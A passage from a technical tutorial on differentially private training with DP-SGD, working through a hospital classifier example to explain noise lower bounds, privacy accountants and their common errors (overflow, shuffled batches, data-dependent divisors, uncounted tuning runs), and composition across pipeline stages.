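When the sequence is in a batch, it shifts the noisy sum by at most 1/0.6143, or 1.6 standard deviations of the noise. An attacker could notice that fairly easily if they knew which batch to examine, but they have to allow for odds of 24,500 to 1 against the sequence being in any particular batch. For one update to produce a privacy loss of 2, its output has to be about 157,000 times as likely with the sequence in the batch as without it. This requires a noise draw 6.5 standard deviations in the direction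 of the shift, which has a probability of about 3 in 100 billion. With four chances for this to happen, the probability is roughly 1.3 in 10 billion, the same order of magnitude as the reported delta.

The same calculation applies to the hospital, with sigma = 0.6143. Since q is 0.01, a ratio of 640 is enough, which takes 3.2 standard deviations. Each note is sampled in about 100 updates, so the probability that at least one update leaks this much is about 8%.

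Epsilon also depends on the accountant here. The team used a numerical accountant. For the same settings, the moments accountant at whole-number lambda gives an epsilon of about 3.8, because the small delta makes the ln(1/δ)/λ term large and the cliff limits lambda to 6.

VaultGemma's guarantee protects a sequence of 1,024 tokens, not a whole document or person. The training mixture repeats some documents up to seven times, and each repeat counts as a separate sequence. By the rule for k records, a text that appears seven times has an epsilon of 14. Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain in *VaultGemma*, the blog post announcing the model, that if many sequences contain a fact, the model will generally be able to provide it. They recommend protecting the whole user wherever the data show which records belong to whom, as the hospital's data do.

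Training VaultGemma privately also greatly reduced its accuracy and took a lot of computation. On the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, it scored 11.2, against 39.8 for a non-private Google model of the same size and 6.0 for GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Sinha and McKenna judged VaultGemma about as useful as non-private models from about five years earlier. Training used 2,048 of Google's AI chips.

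### A proven lower limit on the noise

If more data allows less noise, one might hope that sigma can shrink towards zero as datasets grow. Ertan and van Dijk (2026), in *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD*, prove that it can do so only extremely slowly. They study a single epoch in which the program shuffles the records and cuts them into m equal batches, so each record enters exactly one update. Then at least one of two things is true. Either

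σ ≥ 1/√(2 ln m)

or there is an attack whose true-positive rate exceeds its false-positive rate by at least

½ × (1 − 1/√(4π ln m))

(They state the second part as a distance κ between the attacker's best trade-off curve and the line of random guessing. The gap between the two rates is √2 times κ.)

For the hospital, m is 100, the limit on sigma is 0.33, and the gap is 43 percentage points. The limit is 0.24 for ImageNet, with 1.3 million images in batches of 256, and falls only to 0.17 for LAION-5B, with 5.8 billion images. VaultGemma's noise multiplier of 0.61 is nearly three times its limit of about 0.22.

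#### The attack behind the proof

The proof describes an attack and calculates how well it does. The attacker, whom the moments accountant also assumes, can subtract the other records' gradients and look only along the direction of the target record's gradient. This leaves one number for each of the m updates, measured in standard deviations of the noise.

If the target is absent, all m numbers are drawn from a standard normal distribution. If it is present, one of them, in an unknown position, is drawn with a mean of 1/σ instead of 0. The attacker answers "present" if the largest number is above 1/σ.

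When the target is present, the shifted number exceeds its mean, 1/σ, half the time, so the attack succeeds at least half the time. When the target is absent, a false alarm requires one of m ordinary draws to exceed 1/σ. If σ is below the limit, 1/σ is more than √(2 ln m), and a single draw exceeds it with probability at most 1/(m × √(4π ln m)). Multiplying by m gives a false-alarm rate of at most 1/√(4π ln m). The gap in the theorem follows from these two rates.

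The limit has this form because √(2 ln m) is about the size of the largest of m standard normal draws. Noise can hide one record's shift among the other updates only while the shift is no larger than the most extreme noise draws. The moments accountant has the same limit. Sampling at a rate of 1/m reduces its leading term by a factor of m², but at the limit e^(1/σ²) is also exactly m², which cancels the whole benefit of sampling.

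The hospital includes each note at random in each batch instead of shuffling, and Ertan and van Dijk extend their result to that case. A given record then has a probability of about 1/e of appearing in no batch during an epoch, so they multiply the guaranteed gap by 1 − 1/e, about 0.63. The limit on sigma is unchanged.

#### Epsilon and accuracy at the limit

The theorem alone shows only that epsilon must be at least about 1. The large values in the paper come from a separate calculation, in which Ertan and van Dijk set sigma exactly at the limit and ran accountants that Chua and colleagues had built for shuffled batches. For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, the limit on sigma is 0.29 with batches of 128. Epsilon is then at least 19.5 after one epoch, 103.7 after 10 and 219.2 after 25. A second accountant gives upper bounds within 0.01 of these values at this batch size, so they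 are practically exact. Across six datasets and many batch sizes, epsilon at the limit was never below 11.

Even this ineffective amount of noise cut the accuracy of a standard image network, trained on CIFAR-10 with batches of 128, from 80.1% to 40.4% after 10 epochs and from 82.2% to 43.4% after 25.

I don't think a sigma of 0.29 has to reduce accuracy as much as those figures suggest. Ertan and van Dijk chose the learning rate and other settings by training without noise, then used the same settings for the noisy runs. With batches of 1,024 and a slightly higher sigma of 0.36, the same network lost much less accuracy, falling from 77.9% to 67.0% after 25 epochs. On news classification, a text task closer to the hospital's, one mid-sized model with batches of 1,024 lost no accuracy. Abadi and colleagues reached 73% on CIFAR-10 in 2016 with a sigma of 6, about twenty times as high, at an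 epsilon of 8. They used layers pre-trained on a similar image set, which they treated as public. They also used batches of up to 4,000, so their noise per example in the batch was lower than in the run that fell to 40.4%.

#### What follows for someone choosing sigma

A noise multiplier above the limit does not guarantee a meaningful epsilon. The hospital's limit is 0.33, and a sigma of 0.5 is well above it but still gives an epsilon of 65 for the full run. The theorem also covers only one epoch, and Ertan and van Dijk leave its extension to many epochs as an open problem.

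It also assumes the strongest attacker and a target record whose gradient reaches the full clipping norm. Ertan and van Dijk attribute the limitation to this attacker model, not to DP-SGD itself. But the hospital's epsilon is a guarantee against that attacker, so the limit applies to any epsilon the hospital publishes using the standard accounting, even if it releases only the finished classifier.

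### Choosing sigma for a target epsilon

Epsilon does not depend on what the notes contain, only on how many there are and how training uses them. The hospital can therefore settle sigma before it touches the data:

1. Fix the privacy unit, delta and the target epsilon. Say the hospital wants epsilon ≤ 1 per patient.
2. Choose the batch size and the number of epochs, which determine q and T.
3. Search for the smallest sigma that meets the target. *Personalized DP-SGD using Sampling Mechanisms* (2023) prints a routine for this. It doubles sigma until the accountant's epsilon is below the target, then repeatedly halves the interval between a sigma that is too small and one that is large enough, and stops when epsilon is within a set tolerance of the target.
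4. Compare sigma with the batch size, and go back to step 2 if the noise looks too strong for the model to learn.
5. After training, recompute epsilon from the number of updates that actually ran.

For the hospital's plan, step 3 returns a sigma of 5, which gives an epsilon of 0.995. Libraries automate this step. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) used Opacus, a popular DP-SGD library, to calculate the noise level from a target epsilon, a delta, the number of epochs, the sampling scheme and the clipping norm. Opacus also reported the actual epsilon at the end.

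Step 4 requires judgement, mostly about the batch size. The key quantity is sigma divided by the batch size, which McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) call the noise-batch ratio in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*. It measures the noise added to the average gradient, and they find that this noise usually outweighs the randomness from sampling the batch.

A larger batch raises the sampling rate q, so the same epsilon requires a larger sigma. The next table keeps the hospital's epsilon fixed at 1.26 and its number of notes at 60,000.

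| Batch size | Epochs | Updates | Sigma needed | Noise-batch ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 100 | 100,000 | 1.42 | 0.024 |
| 600 | 100 | 10,000 | 4 | 0.0067 |
| 6,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 12.5 | 0.0021 |
| 60 | 10 | 10,000 | 0.94 | 0.016 |
| 6,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 39 | 0.0065 |

In the first three rows the hospital computes the same number of gradients. A larger batch gives cleaner updates but fewer of them, and the two effects nearly cancel. Tramèr and Boneh (2020), in *Differentially Private Learning Needs Better Features (or Much More Data)*, argue formally and confirm in experiments that batch size has little influence on accuracy when the number of epochs is fixed and the learning rate is scaled in proportion to the batch. The total noise in the weights is then proportional to σ√T, which is 449, 400 and 395 in the three rows. The smallest batch does a little worse because its sigma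 is closest to the point below which epsilon rises steeply.

This conflicts with the 2016 paper's advice to use a batch size of roughly the square root of the number of examples, which is about 245 for the hospital. But Abadi and colleagues varied the batch size while holding sigma and the learning rate fixed, so larger batches used up the privacy budget sooner, which makes Tramèr and Boneh's comparison fairer.

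If the hospital instead keeps the number of updates at 10,000 and uses more computation, increasing the batch from 60 to 600 cuts the noise-batch ratio by more than half. Increasing it again to 6,000 takes another ten times as much computation and lowers the ratio by about 2%. *Private Ad Modeling with DP-SGD* (2022) reports the same plateau for models that predict clicks on advertisements. Larger batches still bring a smaller gain because they reduce sampling randomness. *Not all noise is accounted equally* (2021) argues for large batches because this randomness disturbs training without counting toward the privacy guarantee, so it is better to have less of it and more Gaussian noise, which does count.

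A larger batch helps most when sigma would otherwise be near the range where epsilon rises steeply as sigma falls. VaultGemma is in that position, and its designers advised training a much smaller model with a much larger batch than one would without privacy. The hospital's sigma of 4 is already high enough that a larger batch would not help much.

Training on more patients would lower epsilon. With 120,000 notes and the same batch size, sigma and number of updates, it falls from 1.26 to about 0.62. Sinha and McKenna find that raising epsilon brings diminishing returns unless the computing budget or the amount of data also grows.

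Comparing the accuracy of several sigmas in step 4 means training on the real notes several times, and the hospital must count the privacy loss of each run. It can avoid most of this loss by making the comparison on public medical text. Since the model's accuracy depends mainly on its size, the number of updates and the noise-batch ratio, the hospital can test a ratio with a modest batch and then use the accountant to compute epsilon for a larger batch with the same ratio. In the hospital's plan, raising the ratio from 0.0067 to 0.0083 would lower epsilon from 1.26 to 1, so the hospital would need to test whether the classifier is still accurate enough at the higher ratio.

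## Checking the number: accountant settings and training code

An accountant is a small program that computes epsilon from only q, sigma, T and delta, without checking the notes or the training code. With poor settings, epsilon comes out larger than necessary, and the hospital reports a weaker privacy guarantee than it could. If the training code does something the accountant does not assume, epsilon comes out too small, and the hospital claims a stronger guarantee than the training provides.

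### One noise level, many epsilons

Jayaraman and Evans (2019) trained models to the same target epsilon under several accounting methods, and their attacks worked best on the models that used the newest methods. In *That which we call private*, Erlingsson, Mironov and colleagues (2019) attribute this to the amount of noise, not to a weakness in the newer methods. A better method proves a given epsilon with less noise, so the more vulnerable models had been trained with less noise.

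To show this, they retrained a classifier on shopping records and compared models by noise level instead of by epsilon. In the table, basic composition adds up the epsilons of all the steps. The last column gives the true-positive rate of a membership inference attack at a 5% false-positive rate, where random guessing would also get 5%.

| Noise multiplier | Basic composition | Strong composition | Rényi accounting | Attack's true-positive rate |
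|---|---|---|---|---|
| 136.67 | 4.07 | 0.31 | 0.05 | 5% |
| 13.76 | 51.2 | 4.23 | 0.5 | 5.3% |
| 6.99 | 125 | 12.3 | 1 | 5.6% |
| 1.06 | 8,421 | 37,722 | 10 | 7.8% |
| 0.44 | 44,770 | 350 million | 100 | 8.9% |

For one model trained with a noise multiplier of 1.06, three accounting methods give epsilons between 10 and 37,722. All three are valid upper bounds, and the model's accuracy and attack result are the same whichever one is reported. Strong composition gives a larger epsilon than plain addition here because its formula contains the term k × ε × (e^ε − 1) for k steps, which becomes very large when each step has a large epsilon. Two published epsilons are comparable only if the same kind of accountant produced them.

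The epsilon proven for a finished model can fall years later, when someone finds a better proof. Nasr, Song and colleagues (2021) think these improvements have ended for the standard attacker, because the strongest attack in *Adversary Instantiation* already reaches the bound. Better accounting can still lower epsilon for anyone whose software doesn't yet use the best proofs.

### An accountant that tries too few moments

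The moments accountant takes the lowest epsilon over a chosen list of lambdas. At sigma = 10, the hospital's epsilon is lowest at lambda = 48, which gives the 0.49 in the sigma table. If the list stops at 32, the program returns an epsilon of 0.53.

That is a small loss, but it grows with the noise. The part of epsilon that comes from delta is ln(1/δ)/λ, so with lambda capped at 32 and the hospital's delta, epsilon can't fall below 0.36 however much noise the hospital adds. At sigma = 40, the capped list gives an epsilon of 0.37 and a longer list gives 0.12. A sign of this loss is that the best lambda is the last on the list. Software that prints Rényi orders, which are one higher than lambda, would show "optimal order: 33".

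The choice of lambdas also affects epsilon at low noise. At sigma = 0.5, whole-number lambdas give an epsilon of 65, and allowing lambda = 0.5 lowers it to about 49.

### Moments that overflow

If the accountant prints infinity, that is the right answer when σ is zero. Otherwise the likely cause is floating-point overflow. The last term of the binomial sum contains exp(λ(λ+1)/(2σ²)), and a double-precision number cannot hold anything above about e^709. The exponential exceeds that limit at λ = 151 when σ is 4, at 38 when σ is 1, and at 19 when σ is 0.5.

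One infinite moment does no harm, because the program takes the minimum over the others. The final epsilon is infinite only if every lambda on the list overflows, which can happen if the list contains only large values. Summing the terms in log space and including small lambdas prevents this.

In a worse variant, which is easy to miss, the factor q^(λ+1) rounds to zero. For q = 0.01, this happens from λ = 161. Multiplying zero by infinity gives "not a number", and checking whether that value exceeds the privacy budget returns false, so code that relies on this check to stop training would never stop it.

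### Numerical accountants

A numerical accountant avoids the slack in Markov's inequality by working with the whole distribution of the privacy loss. Koskela, Jälkö and Honkela (2019), in *Computing Tight Differential Privacy Guarantees Using FFT*, do it as follows:

1. Write down the distribution of the privacy loss for one update. For DP-SGD it follows from the two distributions on a line that the moments accountant also uses.
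2. Cut it off at some large loss L in both directions and store it as a table of values at evenly spaced points.
3. Work out the distribution of the sum of T such losses. Adding independent quantities means convolving their distributions, which would take thousands of rounds here. A Fourier transform turns convolution into multiplication, so the program transforms the table once, raises every entry to the power T, and transforms back.
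4. Compute delta for a given epsilon by adding up the probability of every loss s above epsilon, weighted by 1 − e^(ε−s).
5. Search for the epsilon that gives the wanted delta.

The moments accountant gives a looser bound partly because it doesn't use the weight in step 4. The definition allows an output to be up to e^epsilon times as likely with the note as without it, so only the probability above that limit counts toward delta. The older argument counts the full probability of any output whose loss exceeds epsilon. With an epsilon of 1, an output with a loss of 1.5 should add only 39% of its probability to delta.

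Cutting and tabulating introduce errors that could push epsilon either way. *Tight Differential Privacy for Discrete-Valued Mechanisms and for the Subsampled Gaussian Mechanism* (Koskela, Jälkö and colleagues, 2020) therefore computes strict lower and upper bounds on epsilon. *Numerical Composition of Differential Privacy* (Gopi, Lee and Wutschitz, 2021) adjusts the table so that its mean equals the true mean. The rounding errors of the steps then largely cancel, so a much coarser table suffices and the lower and upper bounds nearly coincide. The published epsilon should be the upper bound.

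A numerical accountant improves most on Rényi accounting when sigma is small. For sigma = 0.5, 10,000 steps in a single epoch and delta = 10⁻⁶, *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* gives an upper bound on epsilon of 1.96 with a numerical accountant and 3.43 with Rényi accounting. Such a gap matters for training because, according to Gopi and colleagues, lowering epsilon from 2 to 1 can allow four times as many epochs.

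For the hospital's run at sigma = 4, the exact epsilon is about 0.95. There is an intermediate value too, and the hospital's software will probably print it. Current Rényi accountants convert with a tighter rule than the 2016 one:

ε = ε_a + ln((a−1)/a) + (ln(1/δ) − ln a)/(a−1)

At order 17 this gives 1.04. The classifier's epsilon is therefore 1.26, 1.04 or 0.95, depending on the calculation, and 0.95 falls within the strong tier. The hospital can keep quoting 1.26, which is valid, if cautious, but it should name the accountant.

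The "GDP" (Gaussian differential privacy) accountant can report an epsilon well below the true one because it treats the total privacy loss as exactly normal. Gopi and colleagues show this in a test with sigma = 0.8 and q = 0.001. *An information theorist's tour of differential privacy* (2025) describes a refinement, the saddle-point accountant, which reweights the distribution before applying the normal approximation and gives precise bounds. In a report, "PLD" (privacy loss distribution) or "PRV" (privacy loss random variable) indicates a numerical accountant, "RDP" or "moments" a somewhat loose bound, and "GDP" or "CLT" (central limit theorem) an approximation that needs checking with another accountant.

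### Shuffled batches accounted as random ones

Every epsilon computed for the hospital so far assumes Poisson sampling, in which each note enters each batch independently. Most training code instead shuffles the notes and cuts them into equal batches. Abadi and colleagues acknowledged in 2016 that they batched this way but assumed independent sampling for ease of analysis. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) finds that many large-scale implementations still shuffle because it is faster.

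Substituting shuffled, fixed-size batches for Poisson sampling can weaken privacy substantially because the other notes can reveal which batch contains the target. Suppose every other note has a clipped gradient of −1 in some direction and the target's is +1. With shuffled batches of 600, every batch sums to −600 except the target's, which sums to −598. Under Poisson sampling, batch sizes vary at random, and the proven guarantee holds for the target whatever the other notes are.

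*How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* compares Poisson sampling with shuffling over one epoch. At sigma = 0.5 and 10,000 steps, epsilon is below 1.96 with Poisson sampling but at least 10.994 with shuffling. It would be 10.997 without shuffling, so the random order adds almost no privacy. At sigma = 1.3, epsilon is below 0.031 with Poisson sampling and above 0.26 with shuffling, so the values are smaller but the ratio between them is no smaller.

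*Scalable DP-SGD* (Chua, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) extends the result to many epochs, and its formulas apply to the hospital. If the hospital's program shuffles the notes once and keeps that order for all 100 epochs, each note is in the same batch every time. For privacy, releasing 100 noisy gradients from that batch is equivalent to releasing one with sigma divided by √100, which gives 0.4. The resulting epsilon is 13.2, not 1.26. The lower bound for shuffling and the exact value for a fixed order both round to 13.2.

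If the program reshuffles before every epoch, the true epsilon is probably much lower, because the large gaps occur mainly at values of sigma smaller than 4. But a guarantee needs an upper bound, and when Chua and colleagues tried the existing upper bounds for shuffling, many were no better than the bound for a fixed order. The hospital might be unable to prove an epsilon below 13.2, even if the model's real epsilon is near 1.

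If the training code shuffles the data but the accountant assumes Poisson sampling, the computed epsilon can be too high as well as too low. It can be too high when epsilon is large, because shuffling can then need less noise than Poisson sampling for the same guarantee.

The fault is easy to spot in a log of batch sizes. Under Poisson sampling, the hospital's batch sizes should vary around 600 with a standard deviation of about 24, so if every batch has exactly 600 notes, the sampling is not Poisson. In code, the usual sign is a data loader with a fixed batch size and a shuffle option, used with an accountant whose sampling rate is set to 600/60,000. The accountant's Poisson analysis also doesn't cover loaders that shuffle only within a buffer smaller than the dataset, or those that draw exactly 600 notes afresh for each step. Chua and colleagues note that the latter scheme gives weaker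 privacy than Poisson sampling.

The obstacle to honest Poisson sampling is mostly practical, because chips and compilers want batches of constant size. Chua and colleagues solve this by setting a maximum size B. Smaller batches get dummy examples with zero weight, and larger ones lose examples until they fit. The trimming adds a small term to delta:

T × (1 + e^ε) × Pr[batch size > B]

The hospital's extra term depends strongly on B. With B = 700, the term is greater than 1, so the guarantee is meaningless. With B = 800, the term is about 10⁻¹⁰, a hundred-thousandth of the hospital's delta.

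On a dataset of 46 million ad impressions, Chua and colleagues found that models trained this way were about as accurate as models trained on shuffled batches with the same sigma. Software support has also improved. Google's JAX-Privacy library, described in *Differentially private machine learning at scale with JAX-Privacy* (Balle and McKenna, 2025), includes tools for building batches and padding variable-sized ones.

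Another remedy is random allocation, which keeps the convenience of shuffling but changes the privacy proof. The sampler independently assigns each record to one or more random steps, for example one per epoch. Ertan and van Dijk list several such samplers with Poisson-like accounting. *Fast Privacy Loss Accounting for Random Allocation via Multiscale FFT* (2026) presents a numerical accountant for this scheme. A hospital that uses random allocation needs to compute its guarantee with a tool of this kind, not with the Poisson formula.

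### Which neighbours the accountant compares

The hospital's epsilon of 1.26 is for neighbouring datasets that differ by adding or removing one note. Under the replace-one definition, the same training run has a larger epsilon. For that case, Koskela and colleagues (2019) compare a mixture that shifts to +1 with probability q against one that shifts to −1 with the same probability. For the hospital, a numerical accountant would give an epsilon of about 2.0 under replace-one, compared with 0.95 under add-or-remove.

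A reader needs only the published ε and δ to convert a guarantee for removing a record into one for replacing a record. The converted guarantee is (2ε, (1 + e^ε) × δ), because a replacement is a removal followed by an addition. For the hospital, ε rises from 1.26 to 2.52 and δ rises to about 0.000045.

Both definitions are valid. Epsilon is understated only if a reader mistakes an add-or-remove figure for a replace-one figure, or compares one model's add-or-remove 1.26 with another's replace-one 2.52 and concludes that the first is twice as private. The phrase "differ in one record" fits either definition, so a reader has to look for the full definition or the accountant's setting.

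A third definition, zero-out, replaces a note with a blank record whose gradient is zero. For Poisson sampling, its epsilon is the same as for adding or removing a note. *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (2024) notes that researchers increasingly use it because it allows a fair comparison with shuffling, where removing a record would leave one batch short. Zero-out also suits the hospital, which intends to tell everyone that it trained on 60,000 notes, because both datasets have the same number of records.

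### Dividing by a number that depends on the data

After adding noise, DP-SGD divides the sum by a batch size. The accountant treats this step as post-processing and ignores it, which is correct if the divisor is a constant, but the code often computes the divisor from the data. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, May 2026) gives a corrected analysis for three such divisors: the expected batch size N × q, the actual batch size, and the expected size rounded down to a whole number.

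The leak comes from the noise. If removing one note changes the divisor, it also changes the scale of the noise in every coordinate of the gradient. In a model with a million weights, the attacker can estimate that scale from a million noise values per update. Epsilon therefore depends on the size of the model, which it usually does not. Wang and colleagues prove that the guarantee from their analysis weakens as the number of weights grows.

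The hospital's dataset size is the worst case for rounding down. With 60,000 notes the divisor is 600. With 59,999 it is 599.99, which rounds down to 599 and makes the noise 0.17% larger. An attacker can estimate the noise's standard deviation from a million values to within about 0.07%, so a single update separates the two datasets by about 2.4 standard errors. The accountant's epsilon allows a separation of only about 0.25 over the whole run of 10,000 updates. If the dataset had grown from 60,000 to 60,001 notes, the divisor would have stayed at 600 and the standard epsilon would hold.

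Without rounding, the divisor changes by only one part in 60,000, and the attacker needs all 10,000 updates to reach the same 2.4. A value of 2.4 still corresponds to an epsilon of about 12 at the hospital's delta.

Dividing by the actual batch size fails for another reason. The standard proof assumes the attacker knows which other notes are in the batch. If there are 600 of them, a divisor of 601 reveals that the patient's note is there too. The note also shifts the average more than the accountant assumes, because it changes the divisor for the other gradients. Wang and colleagues find that this shift grows from 1/σ to almost 2/σ.

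The calculation for the hospital assumes the same strong attacker as the accountant does. Someone who sees only the finished classifier would learn much less. The experiments of Wang and colleagues are also far from a real training run. They audit single updates with sigma = 10 on datasets of two to five records, because their test needs too much computation for larger ones. For 60,000 records they plot theoretical bounds. In those plots, the methods that divide by the expected batch size have visibly weaker guarantees than claimed, while the one that divides by the actual batch size stays close to its claim.

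N × q, rounded or not, reveals the size of the dataset. If the hospital has announced that size, it can state its guarantee for zero-out neighbours. Both datasets then have the same N and the same divisor, so the standard epsilon still holds.

Still, the fault is easy to avoid. The hospital can write 600 into the code as a number chosen in advance, not computed from the data. The same applies to q and T, since a program that computes the number of updates from the dataset's length may run an extra update when a note is added. In Opacus, the setting `loss_reduction="sum"` skips the division, and the hospital can include the factor of 1/600 in a fixed learning rate.

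Opacus users should check their version because the batch size used as the divisor has changed. Wang and colleagues' version table lists the actual batch size for Opacus 0.13, the expected size for 0.14 and 0.15, and the expected size rounded down for 1.0 to 1.5.4, though their introduction dates the last change to 1.5. They also cite an earlier audit of Opacus on a small dataset, in which the accountant reported an epsilon of about 1.2 but the attack demonstrated about 2.5.

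### Training runs that nobody counted

Suppose the hospital trains ten classifiers at sigma = 4, with different learning rates and clipping norms, and releases the most accurate one. The accountant starts from zero for each run and prints an epsilon of 1.26 each time. The epsilon of the whole procedure is higher, because the notes influenced all ten models and the choice among them. One patient's unusual note could change which settings produce the most accurate model, so the chosen learning rate itself carries information about the notes.

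The simplest valid approach is to count all the updates as one long run. Ten runs make 100,000 updates, for which the moments accountant gives an epsilon of 4.2. That covers the release of all ten models, so it also covers the release of only the best one. To stay at 1.26 for the whole search, the hospital would need a sigma of about 12.5 in every run, which would make each model less accurate. Special selection procedures give a smaller total epsilon than counting all the runs. They draw the number of runs at random and release only the best model, and the total is a small multiple of a single run's epsilon.

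Tuning hyperparameters on the real notes without noise is worse than leaving noisy tuning runs out of the privacy accounting. The chosen settings then come from a step with no privacy guarantee, so no finite epsilon covers the whole procedure.

A hyperparameter search left out of the privacy accounting makes the reported epsilon too small. The search rarely appears in the training script, so the script looks correct. Signs of a search include a folder of sweep configurations, a grid of learning rates in an appendix, or a sentence about choosing the best of several settings on validation data. If a report gives tuned settings and an epsilon that covers only one run, the reader should ask what data the settings were tuned on.

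### The order in which to check

Checking the training code takes priority over checking the accountant's settings, because a fault in the code can raise the true epsilon tenfold and often can't be repaired after training. The settings can be checked later, since anyone can rerun the accountant without using the notes.

1. Look at the batch sizes in the log, and if they are all equal, find out how the program orders the records. Nothing else is worth computing until the sampler and the accountant match.
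2. List every run that used the notes, including failed and abandoned ones, and note whether each had noise.
3. Search the code for every place where the length of the dataset or of a batch enters a calculation.
4. Write down the definition of neighbours and the privacy unit, and confirm that the accountant uses the same ones.
5. Recompute epsilon with a numerical accountant from the sigma, q and T that actually ran. If only a moments accountant is available, make sure that the best lambda is not at either end of its list.

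If the hospital passes the first four checks, the fifth will lower its epsilon from 1.26 to about 0.95. If it shuffled the data once and kept the order, it should publish an epsilon of 13.2 unless it retrains with Poisson batches.

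## Adding up the privacy cost of several stages

The hospital's epsilon of 1.26 covers one training run. If the hospital had also trained its word embedding with DP-SGD, on the same 60,000 notes and with the classifier's settings (q = 0.01, sigma = 4 and 10,000 updates), each stage would have an epsilon of 1.26 at delta = 0.00001. But every note would have influenced two outputs, and an attacker who held both could combine them.

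*Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* describes an employer that pays for health benefits and may see how many of its staff receive cancer treatment. The count reveals little about anyone, but if it rises on the day a new employee starts, the employer can guess that the new employee is receiving treatment. Adding noise to each count hides the change, but an attacker who collects enough noisy answers can average the noise away. Always returning the same noisy answer to a repeated question prevents this, but *Why Privacy Needs Composition* explains that an attacker can get around that defense by asking many random questions. Every release from the same data therefore adds to the privacy loss, and composition theorems put an upper limit on the total.

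### Basic composition

If the embedding stage is (ε₁, δ₁)-differentially private and the classifier stage is (ε₂, δ₂)-differentially private, then the two outputs together are (ε₁ + ε₂, δ₁ + δ₂)-differentially private. For the hospital, the total is ε = 2.52 at δ = 0.00002.

The proof is short when both deltas are zero. Let a be an embedding and b a classifier trained on top of it. The probability of getting this pair is the probability of a, times the probability of b given a. So the pair is more likely on D than on D′ by the factor

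Pr[M₁(D) = a] / Pr[M₁(D′) = a] × Pr[M₂(D, a) = b] / Pr[M₂(D′, a) = b] ≤ e^(ε₁) × e^(ε₂) = e^(ε₁ + ε₂)

Adding up the probabilities of all pairs in a set S gives the definition of differential privacy.

When the deltas are above zero, the argument starts from a fixed embedding a. Here p is the probability that the pair lands in S when the classifier stage runs on D, and p′ is the same probability on D′. The classifier's guarantee gives p ≤ min(1, e^(ε₂) × p′) + δ₂. The capped term lies between 0 and 1, so the embedding's guarantee applies to its average over embeddings as it would to a probability. The average over embeddings from D is therefore at most e^(ε₁) times the average over embeddings from D′, plus δ₁. Without the cap at 1, δ₁ would be multiplied by e^(ε₂).

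The total delta of 0.00002 is too high because it exceeds 1/60,000. The hospital can instead compute each stage's epsilon at half the original delta, which gives a total epsilon of 2.59 at a total delta of 0.00001.

Both epsilons must also apply to the same unit of data. Embedding software usually treats each short window of words as a training example, and one note contains hundreds of windows. If the hospital clipped the gradient of each window, the embedding's epsilon would apply to a window and the classifier's to a note, and their sum would have no meaning. The hospital has to clip the gradient of a whole note in both stages.

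### The second stage must be private for every output of the first

In the inequality for the pair, the same embedding a appears in both the numerator and denominator of the classifier's factor. The classifier stage must therefore be private with the embedding held fixed, for every embedding the first stage could produce, including very unlikely ones. Adaptive composition allows the later stage to use the earlier output in any way, provided this condition holds.

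DP-SGD meets the condition because it clips every note's gradient to length at most C, whatever the embedding table, so the classifier's 1.26 is the same for every table.

A stage without clipping can easily fail to meet its privacy guarantee. Suppose the hospital publishes the average embedding vector of its notes, and sets the noise on the assumption that no vector is longer than 1. That may be true of nearly every embedding table DP-SGD would produce, but the noise in the embedding stage will occasionally produce a table with longer vectors. One note can then move the average further than the noise added to the average was meant to hide. Clipping the vectors to length 1 before averaging fixes this.

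The embedding must meet its condition even if the classifier meets its own, because the sum requires a finite ε₁, and a stage with no guarantee does not have one.

### Strong composition and the shared accountant

Basic composition is the best possible rule for pure differential privacy (delta = 0). Steinke (2022) shows this in *Composition Basics* with k numbers, each published with noise from the Laplace distribution, which falls off exponentially on both sides. Suppose each release has an epsilon of ε/k, and one person's data moves all k numbers in the same direction. Some outputs then have a total privacy loss of exactly ε, so no smaller total epsilon is valid. But such outputs require all k noise draws to fall on the same side, which happens with probability 1/2^k. That probability is one in four for two releases, but about one in a million for twenty, which a small delta can cover.

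Strong composition, also called advanced composition, uses a small extra delta in this way. In the version that Whitehouse, Ramdas and colleagues (2022) give in *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy*, the total for stages with epsilons ε₁, ε₂ and so on is

ε = √(2 ln(1/δ′) × Σ εⱼ²) + Σ εⱼ × (e^(εⱼ) − 1) / (e^(εⱼ) + 1)

and the total delta is the sum of the stages' deltas plus δ′, which the user chooses. For many small stages epsilon grows with the square root of their number, and Smith (2025), in *Lecture 10*, presents the result for stages that each build on the earlier outputs.

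The strong composition formula doesn't help with only two stages. With δ′ = 0.00001 it gives the hospital an epsilon of about 10, four times what simple addition gives. At this δ′, it can't beat addition with fewer than 24 stages, however small their epsilons, and if each stage has an epsilon of 1.26, it needs at least 118 stages. Strong composition was designed for many releases with small epsilons, while a training pipeline usually has a few stages with fairly large ones.

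The hospital can get a tighter guarantee than either rule gives by using the moments accountant, because log moments add over stages just as they add over updates. An embedding run and a classifier run with equal settings together have the same guarantee as one run of 20,000 updates.

| Method | Total epsilon | Total delta |
|---|---|---|
| Strong composition of the two stages | about 10 | 0.00003 |
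| Adding, with each stage at delta = 0.00001 | 2.52 | 0.00002 |
| Adding, with each stage at delta = 0.000005 | 2.59 | 0.00001 |
| One moments accountant for both stages | 1.80 | 0.00001 |
| One numerical accountant for both stages | about 1.4 | 0.00001 |

Combining the two stages' log moments gives an epsilon of 1.80 instead of 2.52 for two reasons. First, adding the stages' separate epsilons counts the delta term, ln(1/δ)/λ, twice. Counting it once at λ = 19, the best value for one stage, gives (24.80 + 11.51)/19 = 1.91, where 24.80 is the combined log moment. Second, a smaller λ is better when the log moment doubles, and λ = 13 gives 1.80. This is close to 1.26 × √2, as expected when the number of updates doubles.

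The hospital can also use the tighter accounting to add less noise. If it wants an epsilon of 1.26 at delta = 0.00001 for the whole pipeline and splits that into an epsilon of 0.63 for each of the two stages, each stage needs a sigma of about 8. With one accountant for both stages, a sigma of 5.6 is enough.

### How published pipelines divide a budget

The shared accountant does not require the stages to be alike. For their network on handwritten digits, Abadi and colleagues first ran a private version of principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the data vary most. It worked as follows:

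1. Take a random sample of the training images and scale each one, as a list of 784 pixel values, to length 1.
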